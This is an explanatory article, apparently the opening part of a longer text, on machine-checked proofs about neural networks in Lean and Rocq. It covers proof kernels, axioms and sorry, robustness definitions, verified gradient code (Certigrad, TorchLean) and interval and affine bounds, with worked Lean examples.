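# Proving safety properties of neural networks in Lean and Rocq, and the limits of machine-checked proof

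## What does a machine-checked proof about a neural network consist of?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Developers normally judge a trained network by counting its mistakes on inputs held back from training. Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that the network, or the software around it, has a stated property on every input the statement covers. People write such proofs in programs called proof assistants, which check every step. The definitions, theorems and proofs are all written in one formal language. Lean and Rocq are two of the best-known proof assistants. Much of the literature still uses Rocq's older name, Coq.

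In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, described an example from ordinary software. An AI with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a data compression library written in C, into Lean, and the translation passed the test suite. The AI then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, at every compression level, for every file smaller than one gibibyte, which is more files than any test suite could run through.

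To produce a machine-checked proof about a neural network, someone defines the network in the formal language of Lean or Rocq, states a property of it as a theorem, and supplies a proof that a small checking program accepts.

### Types, propositions and proofs

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has type `Nat`, the natural numbers, and a function that doubles a number has type `Nat → Nat`. Most programming languages work this way. Lean goes further in that a type may mention a value, and such a type is a dependent type. The usual first example is a list whose type includes its length:

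```lean
inductive Vec (α : Type) : Nat → Type where
  | empty : Vec α 0
  | cons {n : Nat} (head : α) (tail : Vec α n) : Vec α (n + 1)
```

The definition gives two ways to build a vector with entries of type `α`. The empty vector has length 0, and adding an entry to the front of a vector of length `n` gives a vector of length `n + 1`. If a program supplies the empty vector where it needs a `Vec Nat 3`, Lean rejects the program before it runs, because the lengths 0 and 3 do not match.

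Lean's tutorial chapter *Indexed Families* shows why it is useful for a type to record a list's length. The ordinary function for pairing up two lists, given one list of five mountain heights and another of three, returns three pairs and silently drops the other two heights. A version for vectors can require equal lengths in its type, which prevents this mistake. Neural networks mostly multiply lists of weights by lists of inputs, so dropping entries in this way would change what the network computes without any error message.

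Dependent types can also express mathematical statements. In Lean, a proposition is a type, and proving it means constructing a term of that type. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains that one can picture a false proposition as an empty type and a true one as a type with a single element. The implication "if p then q" is the type of functions from proofs of p to proofs of q. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a program has the right type.

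The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a function that many networks apply between their layers. It replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Here it is in Lean, with a theorem that its value is never negative:

```lean
import Mathlib

noncomputable def relu (x : ℝ) : ℝ := max 0 x

theorem relu_nonneg (x : ℝ) : 0 ≤ relu x := le_max_left 0 x
```

The first line loads Mathlib, a shared library of more than 200,000 theorems. The keyword `noncomputable` marks `relu` as a mathematical definition for which Lean generates no executable code. In the last line, the statement is between the theorem's name and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. The proof applies an existing theorem, `le_max_left`, which establishes that a ≤ max(a, b) for any a and b. Setting a to 0 and b to x gives 0 ≤ max(0, x), which is the required statement once Lean unfolds the definition of `relu`. The theorem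 behaves as a function that takes any real number and returns a proof for that number, so one line covers infinitely many inputs.

### Tactics and the kernel

Few people write long proofs as bare terms. They use tactics, which are commands that transform the goal still to be proved:

```lean
theorem relu_nonneg' (x : ℝ) : 0 ≤ relu x := by
  unfold relu
  exact le_max_left 0 x
```

The first tactic replaces `relu x` with its definition, and the second closes the goal. De Moura compares tactics to moves in a game that ends when no goals remain. Some tactics take one small step, while others search through many combinations of known facts.

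A tactic may be complicated and contain bugs, but these do little harm because every tactic has to produce a proof term, which a separate program, the kernel, checks. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing except check proof terms. One of de Moura's slides has a proof that 3 is odd, which has to supply a k such that 3 = 2k + 1. The kernel accepts the proof with k = 1 and rejects it with k = 2, whoever or whatever proposed the number.

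Rocq divides the work in the same way. Its manual calls this the de Bruijn criterion, meaning that the part users must trust stays small however large the rest grows. A bug in the kernel could still let a false theorem through. Lean's developers wrote its kernel in C++, and Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* notes that other implementations exist in Rust and in Lean, so that people can check one against another.

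Agda is a third dependently typed system that appears in work on neural networks. Three further tools do related work on a different footing:

- Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant with simple types. A user there would normally write the length of a vector as a condition in the theorem and leave it out of the type. It too has a small kernel, though this kernel constructs theorems directly, where Lean's checks a finished proof term.
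- Imandra works on models written in a subset of the programming language OCaml, and searches for a proof or a counterexample largely by itself.
- Dafny is a programming language. The programmer annotates code with conditions that must hold before and after it runs, and Dafny turns these into logical formulas for an automatic solver. In normal use no small kernel re-checks the solver's answer, so both the solver and the translation into formulas belong to the trusted base, the collection of things that must be correct for the proved claim to hold.

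### Axioms and "sorry"

Lean also lets a user assume things. An axiom declares that some proposition has a proof without giving one. A false axiom ruins everything built on it, since anything follows from a contradiction:

```lean
axiom oops : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := oops.elim
```

Lean cannot check in general whether an axiom is true or consistent with the others, but it tracks which axioms each proof uses, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. According to the current Lean manual, a finished proof should show at most three. One makes logically equivalent propositions equal, one lets a proof choose an element from any type known to be non-empty, and one makes related objects equal in a quotient type. Any other axiom on the list is an extra assumption. In work on neural networks, such an assumption may be substantial, for instance that an external solver gave the right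 answer.

The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean users put it in unfinished parts and fill them in later. It works for any statement, including false ones:

```lean
theorem relu_lt_one (x : ℝ) : relu x < 1 := sorry
```

`relu_lt_one` is false at x = 1, yet Lean accepts it with a warning. A later theorem that relies on it can still get the editor's ordinary check marks, because the gap is in the earlier proof. Running `#print axioms` on the later theorem reveals the gap as an axiom named `sorryAx`. Anyone evaluating a claim that something was "proved in Lean" should run that command first.

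### The statement and its proof

If the ReLU definition were mistyped as `max 0 (-x)`, the theorem `relu_nonneg` would still be true and would have nearly the same proof. The function would be wrong for every input except zero, but the kernel would still accept the proof, because the theorem doesn't rule out the error. Proving that `relu x = x` whenever x ≥ 0 and that `relu x = 0` whenever x ≤ 0 would rule it out, because these two theorems determine the function completely.

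According to Lean's manual, the software can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement." The formal statement of what a program or network should do is its specification, and somebody has to read it and decide whether it captures what they meant. De Moura expects AI to write proofs, code and even draft specifications, but he still leaves that decision to people. Some properties that matter a great deal in AI safety do not yet have a specification.

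### Networks, margins and robustness

The networks in most of this work are feed-forward: data passes through a fixed sequence of layers and never loops back. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of numbers b, the biases, and applies an activation function such as ReLU to every entry. The final layer usually omits the activation. With L layers and input x:

```text
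h₀    =  x
hₖ    =  ReLU(Wₖ hₖ₋₁ + bₖ)      for k = 1, …, L − 1
f(x)  =  W_L h_(L−1) + b_L
```

A classifier's output f(x) is a list of scores, one for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a Lean library for defining, running and verifying networks, includes a very small example. Its input is an 8-by-8 image of a handwritten digit, represented as 64 numbers, and its output is ten scores. It has a single layer, with a 10-by-64 weight matrix and ten biases, and therefore no ReLU. In TorchLean these dimensions are part of the types, so the type checker rejects a matrix of the wrong shape.

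The margin of class c over class j is the difference of their scores, f_c(x) − f_j(x). If an image gets 4.1 for "3" and 3.6 for "8", the margin of "3" over "8" is 0.5. Ignoring ties, the network predicts c exactly when c has a positive margin over every other class.

Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can flip a network's prediction. Local robustness is the property that no such change exists within a stated distance ε of a given input x:

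```text
for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in every coordinate i:
    f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0   for every class j ≠ c
```

The same thing as a Lean definition, for a network with n inputs and m classes:

```lean
def Robust {n m : ℕ} (f : (Fin n → ℝ) → (Fin m → ℝ))
    (x : Fin n → ℝ) (ε : ℝ) (c : Fin m) : Prop :=
  ∀ y : Fin n → ℝ, (∀ i, |y i - x i| ≤ ε) →
    ∀ j, j ≠ c → f y j < f y c
```

`Fin n` is the type of the n positions in a list of length n, and `∀` means "for every". `Robust f x ε c` is a proposition, hence a type. A proof of it is a function that takes any nearby input y, together with a proof that y is nearby, and returns a proof that the network still assigns y to class c. The definition does not require c to be the correct class, so a network that classifies an image of a 3 and every nearby input as an 8 is robust around that image.

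Testing can refute a statement of this form by finding a single bad input, but it cannot prove it true. In the digit example, suppose a tester tries only three values for each pixel (darker by ε, unchanged, and lighter by ε). That makes 3⁶⁴ images, or around 3.4 × 10³⁰, which would take about a hundred trillion years to test at a billion per second. These tests would still miss all the values in between.

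Nor does it follow that a network which behaves well at the tested points behaves well between them. Three ReLU units suffice to build a counterexample. Take a network with one input t and two classes whose margin is

```text
1 − (2/δ) · [ ReLU(t − a + δ) − 2·ReLU(t − a) + ReLU(t − a − δ) ]
```

The bracket is a narrow triangular bump around the point a. The margin equals 1 except within δ of a, where it dips to −1. If δ is one ten-millionth and a lies somewhere in the middle of an interval of width 0.2, a million random tests in that interval would all miss the region of wrong answers about three times in five. The example is contrived, with huge weights, and random tests do give evidence that failures are rare among inputs drawn in the same way, but an attacker does not draw inputs at random. To exclude the dip, one has to reason about the weights. This is easy for a single layer such as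 the digit classifier, where one can calculate directly which nearby image is worst for each margin, but hard for several layers with ReLUs between them.

### Four things called "the network"

De Moura's zlib theorem applies to the Lean translation and does not cover the widely used C library. This problem is worse for neural networks, because people use the word "network" for at least four things.

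Mathematically, the network is the function f defined above, which maps real numbers to real numbers with unlimited precision. Most verification methods work with this function or a simplified numerical model. `relu_nonneg` is a theorem about a function on the real numbers, and `Robust` is a property of such functions.

To a programmer, a neural network is program text written in PyTorch, the most common framework for training networks, or a file exported from it in an exchange format such as ONNX. Each conversion can change what the network computes. George and colleagues point out that some exporters record only the operations from one run, so a branch that the run did not take can vanish from the file. A robustness certificate for a network with, say, the wrong convention for padding images "is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation." They instead define the network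 once in Lean and use the same computation graph to run it and to prove things about it. They have proved that the translation from program to graph preserves meaning for a restricted class of programs, and leave the proof for arbitrary programs in their library to future work.

Lean keeps two versions of some programs. When a function calls itself, the compiler receives the definition as written, while the kernel receives a translation into more basic operations. Lean then proves equations that relate the kernel's version to the definition as written.

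On a device, the network runs as a sequence of floating-point operations. Most of these round their results, and a graphics processor may also add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. TorchLean can run its networks on such processors, but George and colleagues have not proved that the results agree with the Lean definitions. They treat this agreement as an assumption that users may test, and they mark it as outside what Lean checks.

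Finally, people may mean the whole system in which the network acts. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues study a simulated car that a network steers along a straight road in a crosswind. The safety property is that the car never leaves the road, as long as the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. This property is about the road, the wind and the sensor, but the network only takes in two rescaled sensor readings between 0 and 1 and returns one number.

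A theorem applies only to the object named in its statement, and applying it to any of the others requires another proof or an assumption. Daggitt and colleagues therefore divide their proof into three parts. The first shows that the trained network satisfies an inequality between its inputs and its output. The second shows that this inequality, once converted from rescaled numbers back into metres, implies the condition the controller must meet. The third, written in Agda, shows that any controller meeting that condition keeps the car on the road. The car here is a mathematical model that moves in discrete time steps.

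## Which bugs in neural network code can a proof rule out?

Software that trains a neural network can contain a mistake and still appear to work. The software measures the network's error on examples with a number called the loss, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce it. To find which way to adjust them, it computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. If the gradient code has a bug, the loss may fall slowly or stop falling early. Noisy data or an unsuitable network can have the same effect, and programmers tend to suspect those first. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) gives an example from Theano, a machine learning library then almost ten years old. One model's loss kept diverging in the middle of training. After various experiments, the developers concluded that Theano itself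 probably had a bug, but they had not found the cause or worked out which other models it affected.

### Certigrad

Selsam and colleagues wrote their own training system, Certigrad, in an early version of Lean and proved its gradient code correct. Certigrad handles networks that make random choices as they run. The loss of such a network is an average over all the choices it could make, while the program sees only the choices it happened to draw, so it can only estimate the gradient. The main theorem is that these estimates are right on average:

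```text
average over random draws of  bprop(g, θ, draws)
   =  gradient in θ of ( average over random draws of  cost(g, draws) )
```

Here g is the network, θ its weights, `cost` the loss for one set of draws and `bprop` the gradient code. A small violation of this equation would be hard to find with ordinary testing, because the estimates vary from one draw to the next even when the equation holds.

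The theorem assumes that the network description is well formed, the derivatives exist, the averages (which are integrals) exist, and differentiating inside those integrals is valid. The first draft of the specification had none of these four preconditions. Selsam and colleagues discovered the first two while working on the proof and the other two when they corrected their axioms.

A toy example in the same paper shows how a failed proof exposes a bug. The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), is a smooth relative of ReLU. Suppose a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ) and tries to prove this correct. A tactic that applies the rules of differentiation reduces the goal to

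```text
1 / (1 + eˣ)  =  eˣ / (1 + eˣ)
```

The equation holds only at x = 0, so the proof fails. Its right-hand side is the correct derivative, so the programmer can use it to fix the code. In the real system, trying to prove the code correct exposed two mistakes in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results for reuse.

Selsam and colleagues did not build up calculus from first principles. They assumed standard facts about real numbers, integrals and gradients as axioms, and they warned how easily this goes wrong. The axiom x/x = 1, without the condition x ≠ 0, is enough to prove 0 = 1:

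```text
0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1
```

To run Certigrad, its developers replaced the real numbers with floating-point numbers and handed the matrix operations to Eigen, a C++ library. The theorem covers neither step. They then trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and regenerate its inputs, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Compared with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, the loss fell at the same rate and each pass through the data took 7% longer. Lean checks the proof once, during development, so the proof adds nothing to the running time.

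### Shapes as types

Certigrad's theorem is about gradients, but many bugs are more mundane. According to George and colleagues, arrays of the wrong shape are among the most common faults in deep learning programs. A tensor is an array with any number of dimensions, and in TorchLean its type records its shape. A tensor of shape [3, 5] is a function that takes one of three positions and returns a tensor of shape [5], which is a function from five positions to numbers. The outer function accepts only three positions, so a program cannot read a fourth row.

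A linear layer, which computes Wx + b, then has roughly this type:

```text
linear : Tensor ℝ [m, n] → Tensor ℝ [m] → Tensor ℝ [n] → Tensor ℝ [m]
            weights W          biases b        input x        output
```

Connecting a layer with eight outputs to a layer that expects ten inputs causes a type error. The same check applies to training. TorchLean keeps the weights in a list whose type records every shape and returns the gradients in a list of the same type, so an update cannot combine a weight matrix with a gradient of a different shape.

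Checking shapes doesn't catch every bug. The gradient code for a linear layer has to multiply by the transpose of its weight matrix W, which is W with its rows and columns swapped. If the code multiplies by W itself, Lean rejects it when W is 10-by-64, because the dimensions don't match, but accepts it when W is square. Ruling out the mistake in the square case takes a theorem about the values the code computes.

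### One graph, several number systems

TorchLean states its theorems about a computation graph. Each node records an operator such as `linear` or `relu`, the earlier nodes whose results it uses, and the shape of its output. Nodes can only use earlier nodes, so evaluating them in order always finishes, and a proof can go through them in the same order.

The same graph can be evaluated over different kinds of numbers. Suppose a graph computes ReLU(2x − 1). Over the real numbers, x = 0.7 gives 0.4. Over intervals, the input [0, 1] becomes [−1, 1] after computing 2x − 1 and [0, 1] after the ReLU, which shows that the output lies between 0 and 1 for every input between 0 and 1. In floating-point arithmetic, the nodes round their results. George and colleagues use the real numbers for theorems about derivatives, intervals for bounds, and a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating point for execution.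 Each node is the same operation with the same inputs in all three, so a bound computed for one node cannot accidentally refer to another step of the program.

Like PyTorch, TorchLean can also execute operations immediately, without building a graph first. George and colleagues proved that every such run corresponds to a graph with the same values and gradients, so the theorems about graphs also apply to these runs.

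### The backpropagation theorem

Nearly all training software computes gradients by backpropagation, also known as reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which goes through the graph from the output back to the inputs. For a function with several inputs and outputs, the derivative at a point is a matrix J. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. Backpropagation starts from a list of numbers called the seed, one for each output. George and colleagues proved that for a graph G and an input x

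```text
backprop(G, x, seed)  =  Jᵀ · seed
```

where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. A loss is a single number, so its seed is just 1 and the result is the gradient. The weights count as additional inputs, so the same theorem covers their gradients.

An example with two nodes can be worked by hand:

```text
node 1 (linear):   z = W x + b      W = [ 2  −1 ]   b = [  1 ]   x = [ 1 ]

[ 1   1 ]       [ −4 ]       [ 2 ]
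node 2 (relu):     y = ReLU(z)

forward:           z = (1, −1),     y = (1, 0)
```

Let the seed be (5, 7). ReLU has slope 1 at z₁ = 1 and slope 0 at z₂ = −1. Node 2 multiplies each entry of the seed by the corresponding slope and passes back (5, 0). Node 1 multiplies that by Wᵀ and returns (2·5 + 1·0, −1·5 + 1·0) = (10, −5).

We can also compute this directly. Near this x, the first output is 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 and the second stays at 0. So J has rows (2, −1) and (0, 0), and Jᵀ times (5, 7) is again (10, −5). Code that used W instead of Wᵀ would return (10, 5), which has the right shape but the wrong sign in the second entry.

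The theorem assumes that each operator in the graph has a correct derivative rule of its own. For a linear layer, the derivative with respect to x is W, and someone has to prove once that the layer's backward rule multiplies by Wᵀ. Given such a lemma for every operator, the proof adds one node at a time. Suppose the nodes so far have derivative A and the next node has derivative B. By the chain rule, the whole has derivative BA, and its transpose is AᵀBᵀ. Applying this to a seed means multiplying by Bᵀ first and then by Aᵀ, so the last node is handled first, as in backpropagation.

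The proof also has to cover values that several later nodes use. Backpropagation adds up the gradient contributions from each use. For x · x at x = 3, each factor contributes 3, and the sum is 6, the correct derivative. Code that overwrites the first contribution with the second returns 3. The types would not catch this bug, but the proof would fail.

Certigrad had to assume its calculus, whereas TorchLean takes the definition of a derivative from Mathlib, along with proofs of the basic rules. Each operator still needs its own derivative proof. The paper lists several operators without one, including pooling, which shrinks an image by summarising small patches. In the current version of the repository, George and colleagues have a proof for every operator except custom ones that users define, and an automated check fails if a proof is missing. They also provide a tactic for checking backward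 passes that users write by hand, and their example is again softplus. If the formula is wrong, the tactic stops and displays the equations it could not prove.

ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope changes from 0 to 1. If b₂ in the example were −3, z₂ would be exactly 0, and backpropagation would still return (10, −5) if the code uses a slope of 0 there, or (17, 2) if it uses 1. The theorem for graphs with ReLU therefore adds the condition that no ReLU input is exactly zero. When an input is zero, the proofs only establish which convention the code follows.

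This condition leaves out some real errors. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. With the usual convention of slope 0 at zero, backpropagation returns 0 at x = 0. Exact zeros may be rare when the weights are arbitrary real numbers, but they occur in practice, for instance when part of an image is black and a bias is zero.

### Three bugs that leave the program running

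George and colleagues illustrate the use of all this with three bugs that produce no error message.

One such bug is adding the biases along the wrong axis. A network usually processes a batch of B images at once and returns a table X with B rows and C columns, one column per class. The bias for class j should be added to every entry in column j, giving Xᵢⱼ + bⱼ. Most libraries automatically stretch a small array to fit a larger one, which is called broadcasting, and stretching along the wrong axis gives Xᵢⱼ + bᵢ. In TorchLean, broadcasting is an explicit operation with its own type, so with 32 images and 10 classes the mistake is a type error. With 10 images and 10 classes, both versions pass the type check. A programmer can still catch the mistake by writing the function for arbitrary B and C, because Lean then treats the two as different even if they later turn out equal. Otherwise the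 programmer has to prove that the output is Xᵢⱼ + bⱼ.

Another bug affects language models, which learn to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Inside the model, a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions, and a table of true and false entries, the causal mask, blocks positions that come later. If the mask is off by one, the model can read the token it is supposed to predict. Its training loss then looks excellent, and it fails when it has to write text, because the next token does not exist yet. A wrong mask has the same shape as a right one, so types are no help. The property to prove is this:

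```text
for all texts s and s′ and every position t:
    if s and s′ agree up to position t,
    then the model's outputs on s and s′ agree up to position t
```

A related leak can come from the cache where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If a stale entry stays in the cache, information from the wrong place reaches the output. A proof that the output with the cache equals the output recomputed from the full text would rule this out. For state-space models, which read a sequence one step at a time, TorchLean has lemmas showing that appending inputs leaves earlier outputs unchanged.

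The last bug is numerical overflow. Log-softmax converts scores into logarithms of probabilities by subtracting log(Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)) from each score. If two classes have scores 100 and 0, the sum includes exp(100), which is about 2.7 × 10⁴³. The largest finite 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the sum becomes infinite and the first class gets 100 − ∞ = −∞, the logarithm of zero, even though its probability is almost exactly one. The standard fix is to subtract the largest score from all the scores first, which leaves exponentials of 0 and −100 and gives the right answer, 0.

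The two formulas are equal over the real numbers, and one can prove this in Lean. So a correctness proof over the reals would also hold for the version that overflows. One needs a theorem about floating-point numbers to distinguish them.

TorchLean comes with a collection of such cases called the Bug Zoo, which also includes tokenizer mismatches and inconsistent padding. Many of its entries are small tests that catch a known bug if it comes back, but like other tests, they check only the inputs they run on.

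### Where the GPU comes in

Training at any serious scale happens on graphics processors (GPUs). TorchLean's original interface to CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, consists of declarations like this one, simplified here:

```lean
@[extern "gpu_matmul"]
opaque gpuMatmul (A B : Buffer) : Buffer
```

The first line links the name to a function written in C and CUDA. The second gives its type, and the keyword `opaque` prevents Lean's kernel from using anything about the function beyond that type. Nobody can prove from this declaration that `gpuMatmul` multiplies matrices, because a function that always returned zeros could have the same declaration. Proofs must instead rely on the assumption that GPU results agree with the Lean definitions. George and colleagues spell out what this assumption involves, including the memory layout and the order of additions.

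In the current version, George and colleagues run models on the GPU through LibTorch, the C++ library underneath PyTorch. Lean code still organises the backward pass and records which operations depend on which, but LibTorch computes each operation's value and derivative. The derivative rules that George and colleagues proved correct run only on the CPU. A wrong derivative inside LibTorch would make the gradient wrong without contradicting the backpropagation theorem, which covers only the Lean definitions.

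George and colleagues prove that FlashAttention, a popular fast way of computing attention on a GPU, equals ordinary attention. In the simplified version they print, FlashAttention is defined as ordinary attention with some unused settings for the block size, so the proof is `rfl`, which means that both sides are the same by definition. Such a theorem can justify swapping one operator for the other in a graph, but it doesn't show, as a reader might assume, that a particular GPU program computes attention correctly.

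### Bringing a trained network into Rocq

Most networks are written in PyTorch or a similar framework, so somebody has to convert them before proving anything about them in Lean or Rocq. TorchLean can import a graph from PyTorch and check its structure and types, but these checks do not prove that the graph matches the Python program. Gummersbach, Völlinger and Aleksandrov (2026) proved part of the conversion correct in *A Formally Verified Neural Network Converter for the Interactive Theorem Prover Coq*. Their converter is the first formally verified one for any theorem prover.

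The converter reads a network in the ONNX exchange format and produces a definition in Rocq. Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023) report in *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, an earlier paper written while the project was under way, that most of the converter is itself a Rocq program and that its core is verified. They contrast it with an older Python script that came with no guarantee, and with an import into the non-dependently typed Isabelle that required users to establish correctness separately for each network. Brucker and Stell (2025) provide that import for TensorFlow.js models in *Formalizing Neural Networks*. A verified converter needs only one proof for all the networks it can handle, but it cannot repair an error introduced when PyTorch wrote the ONNX file.

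The Rocq definition uses a network model that Aleksandrov and Völlinger developed, again with dimensions in the types. The model relies on ReLU networks being piecewise affine. The input space of such a network can be divided into polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides, and on each region the network is just Mx + c for some fixed matrix M and vector c. In Rocq, a piecewise affine function is a list of these regions, each with its own M and c, together with a proof that any two pieces agree wherever their regions overlap. For example, ReLU has two pieces, 0 for x ≤ 0 and x for x ≥ 0, and both give 0 at x = 0, where their regions overlap.

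Aleksandrov and Völlinger wrote a program in Rocq that turns an entire network into one such list. It combines each piece of one layer with each piece of the next and rewrites the conditions in terms of the original input. In the two-node example above, one of the four combinations is z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0. Substituting z = Wx + b gives

```text
region:   2x₁ − x₂ + 1 ≥ 0   and   x₁ + x₂ − 4 ≤ 0
output:   y = (2x₁ − x₂ + 1,  0)
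```

The input (1, 2) lies in this region, and the matrix here is the J from the backpropagation example. Once the network is in this form, a standard Rocq tactic for linear inequalities can prove facts about its outputs.

They proved that the list gives the same output as the network for every input in one of its regions. As they point out, this would be trivially true if the regions contained no inputs, so one must also prove that the regions cover every input the network accepts. Size is a practical obstacle, because each additional ReLU in a layer doubles the number of combinations. A single layer of 64 ReLUs has 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion.

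### Correct gradients for the wrong goal

The backpropagation theorem shows that the gradient code computes the correct gradient of the loss function, whatever that function is. If a programmer gets the sign of the loss wrong, training makes the network worse at its task even though every gradient is correct. The theorem also holds for a malware detector trained on mislabelled files, or for a language model trained to write convincing scam messages.

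George and colleagues formalise a less obvious case from self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. The network is commonly trained to give similar outputs for two versions of the same image, such as a cropped one and a recoloured one. If the loss is the sum of squared differences between the outputs, a useless network that returns the same output for every image has the lowest possible loss, zero. In practice people add a penalty for outputs that vary too little, and George and colleagues prove that penalties of this kind are positive for such a collapsed network. They do not try to prove that training with the penalty produces anything useful.

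A theorem about the training code doesn't establish how the trained network will behave, because that also depends on the loss, the data and the course of the training run. Proving something about a particular trained network requires working with its final weights.

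## How is a robustness bound proved?

A proof that a trained network is robust around an input must cover infinitely many nearby inputs. Three common methods calculate a lower bound on the margin that holds for every input within the stated distance. If the bound is positive, the prediction cannot change within that distance. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum of the margin may be higher than the bound.

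The methods are easiest to compare on a network small enough to work through by hand:

```text
z₁ = x₁ − x₂        h₁ = ReLU(z₁)
z₂ = x₁ + x₂        h₂ = ReLU(z₂)
score = h₁ + h₂ − 1.7
```

The network picks the first of two classes when the score is positive, so the score is the margin of the first class over the second. At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1 and the score is 0.3. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The network is robust to these changes if the score stays positive throughout this box.

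### Interval propagation

The simplest method works out a range for every node, starting from the ranges of the inputs:

```text
x₁ ∈ [0.9, 1.1]          x₂ ∈ [−0.1, 0.1]
z₁ = x₁ − x₂  ∈  [0.9 − 0.1, 1.1 + 0.1]  =  [0.8, 1.2]
z₂ = x₁ + x₂  ∈  [0.9 − 0.1, 1.1 + 0.1]  =  [0.8, 1.2]
h₁ and h₂     ∈  [0.8, 1.2]
score         ∈  [0.8 + 0.8 − 1.7, 1.2 + 1.2 − 1.7]  =  [−0.1, 0.7]
```

The lower bound is −0.1, so the method fails to prove robustness, even though the score never gets that low. z₁ is 0.8 only when x₂ is 0.1, and z₂ is 0.8 only when x₂ is −0.1, so no input gives both. The method can't rule out this combination because it keeps separate ranges for z₁ and z₂.

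The ranges are too wide, but they are never wrong. Take one output of a linear layer, y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. If wᵢ is positive or zero, the term wᵢxᵢ is smallest at xᵢ = lᵢ. If wᵢ is negative, it is smallest at xᵢ = uᵢ. Adding up these smallest values and b gives a number that y cannot fall below, and swapping lᵢ with uᵢ gives the upper bound. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the range [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. With `relu` defined as before, the ReLU rule in Lean is

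```lean
theorem relu_interval {l u z : ℝ} (h₁ : l ≤ z) (h₂ : z ≤ u) :
    relu l ≤ relu z ∧ relu z ≤ relu u :=
  ⟨max_le_max le_rfl h₁, max_le_max le_rfl h₂⟩
```

Such rules cover one operator at a time. The soundness theorem for propagation extends them to a whole computation graph:

```text
Suppose that
   every node uses only earlier nodes,
   every input lies in its input range, and
   every operator has a sound rule: whenever the incoming values lie
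       in their ranges, the result lies in the range the rule gives.
Then the value of every node lies in the range computed for that node.
```

Like the proof for backpropagation, this one is by induction along the order of the nodes. The inputs lie in their ranges by assumption. Each later node uses values from earlier nodes, which lie in their ranges by the induction hypothesis, so the operator's rule guarantees that the node's result lies in its range.

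George and colleagues proved this theorem in TorchLean for a supported set of operators. They also proved that the Lean function that computes the ranges follows the rules. Without the second proof, a bug in the function could produce ranges that break the rules, and the theorem would not cover them.

LeanCert, a Lean library for interval arithmetic, uses a similar method on a smaller scale. Its *Verified Neural Network Propagation* proves soundness for a single layer and for a two-layer network. LeanCert stores weights in ordinary lists instead of dependent types, so each theorem must also assume that the dimensions match. *Neural Network Verification Example* applies the two-layer theorem to a network with the same hidden units as the one above, but whose output is their sum without the −1.7. The theorem covers every input within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5) in each coordinate, and the interval rules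 bound the output for these inputs between 0.8 and 1.4.

A comment in that file describes the output after the ReLUs as 2x, where x and y are the two inputs. This is true only where x ≥ y. At (0.4, 0.6), the first ReLU outputs 0 and the ReLU outputs sum to 1.0, while 2x is 0.8. The theorem is unaffected because Lean ignores comments, but a person who relied on this one to understand the theorem would misunderstand the function.

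### Affine bounds

The interval method failed on the example because it treated z₁ and z₂ as if they could vary independently. The remedy is to bound each node by a linear function of the original inputs, plus a constant, and to turn this into a number only at the end. Mathematicians call such functions affine. In the box around (1, 0), z₁ and z₂ are always at least 0.8, so both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged:

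```text
score  =  (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1.7
       =  2x₁ − 1.7
       ≥  2 · 0.9 − 1.7  =  0.1
```

The two occurrences of x₂ cancel, the lower bound is +0.1, and the network is robust on the box. As a Lean theorem, with fractions for the decimals:

```lean
theorem score_pos (x₁ x₂ : ℝ)
    (h₁ : |x₁ - 1| ≤ 1/10) (h₂ : |x₂| ≤ 1/10) :
    0 < relu (x₁ - x₂) + relu (x₁ + x₂) - 17/10 := by
  have a : x₁ - x₂ ≤ relu (x₁ - x₂) := le_max_right 0 _
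  have b : x₁ + x₂ ≤ relu (x₁ + x₂) := le_max_right 0 _
  have c := (abs_le.mp h₁).1
  linarith
```

Lines `a` and `b` use z ≤ ReLU(z), line `c` extracts x₁ ≥ 0.9 from the first assumption, and the tactic `linarith` combines the three inequalities. The proof never uses `h₂` because x₂ cancels, so the score would stay positive however much x₂ changed.

The calculation was this easy because the sign of each ReLU's input was known. If a ReLU's input ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU is undecided: it outputs zero for some inputs in the box and passes others through. No single affine function equals it on the whole range, but two lines can enclose it:

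```text
α·z   ≤   ReLU(z)   ≤   u·(z − l) / (u − l)        for l ≤ z ≤ u and any α from 0 to 1
```

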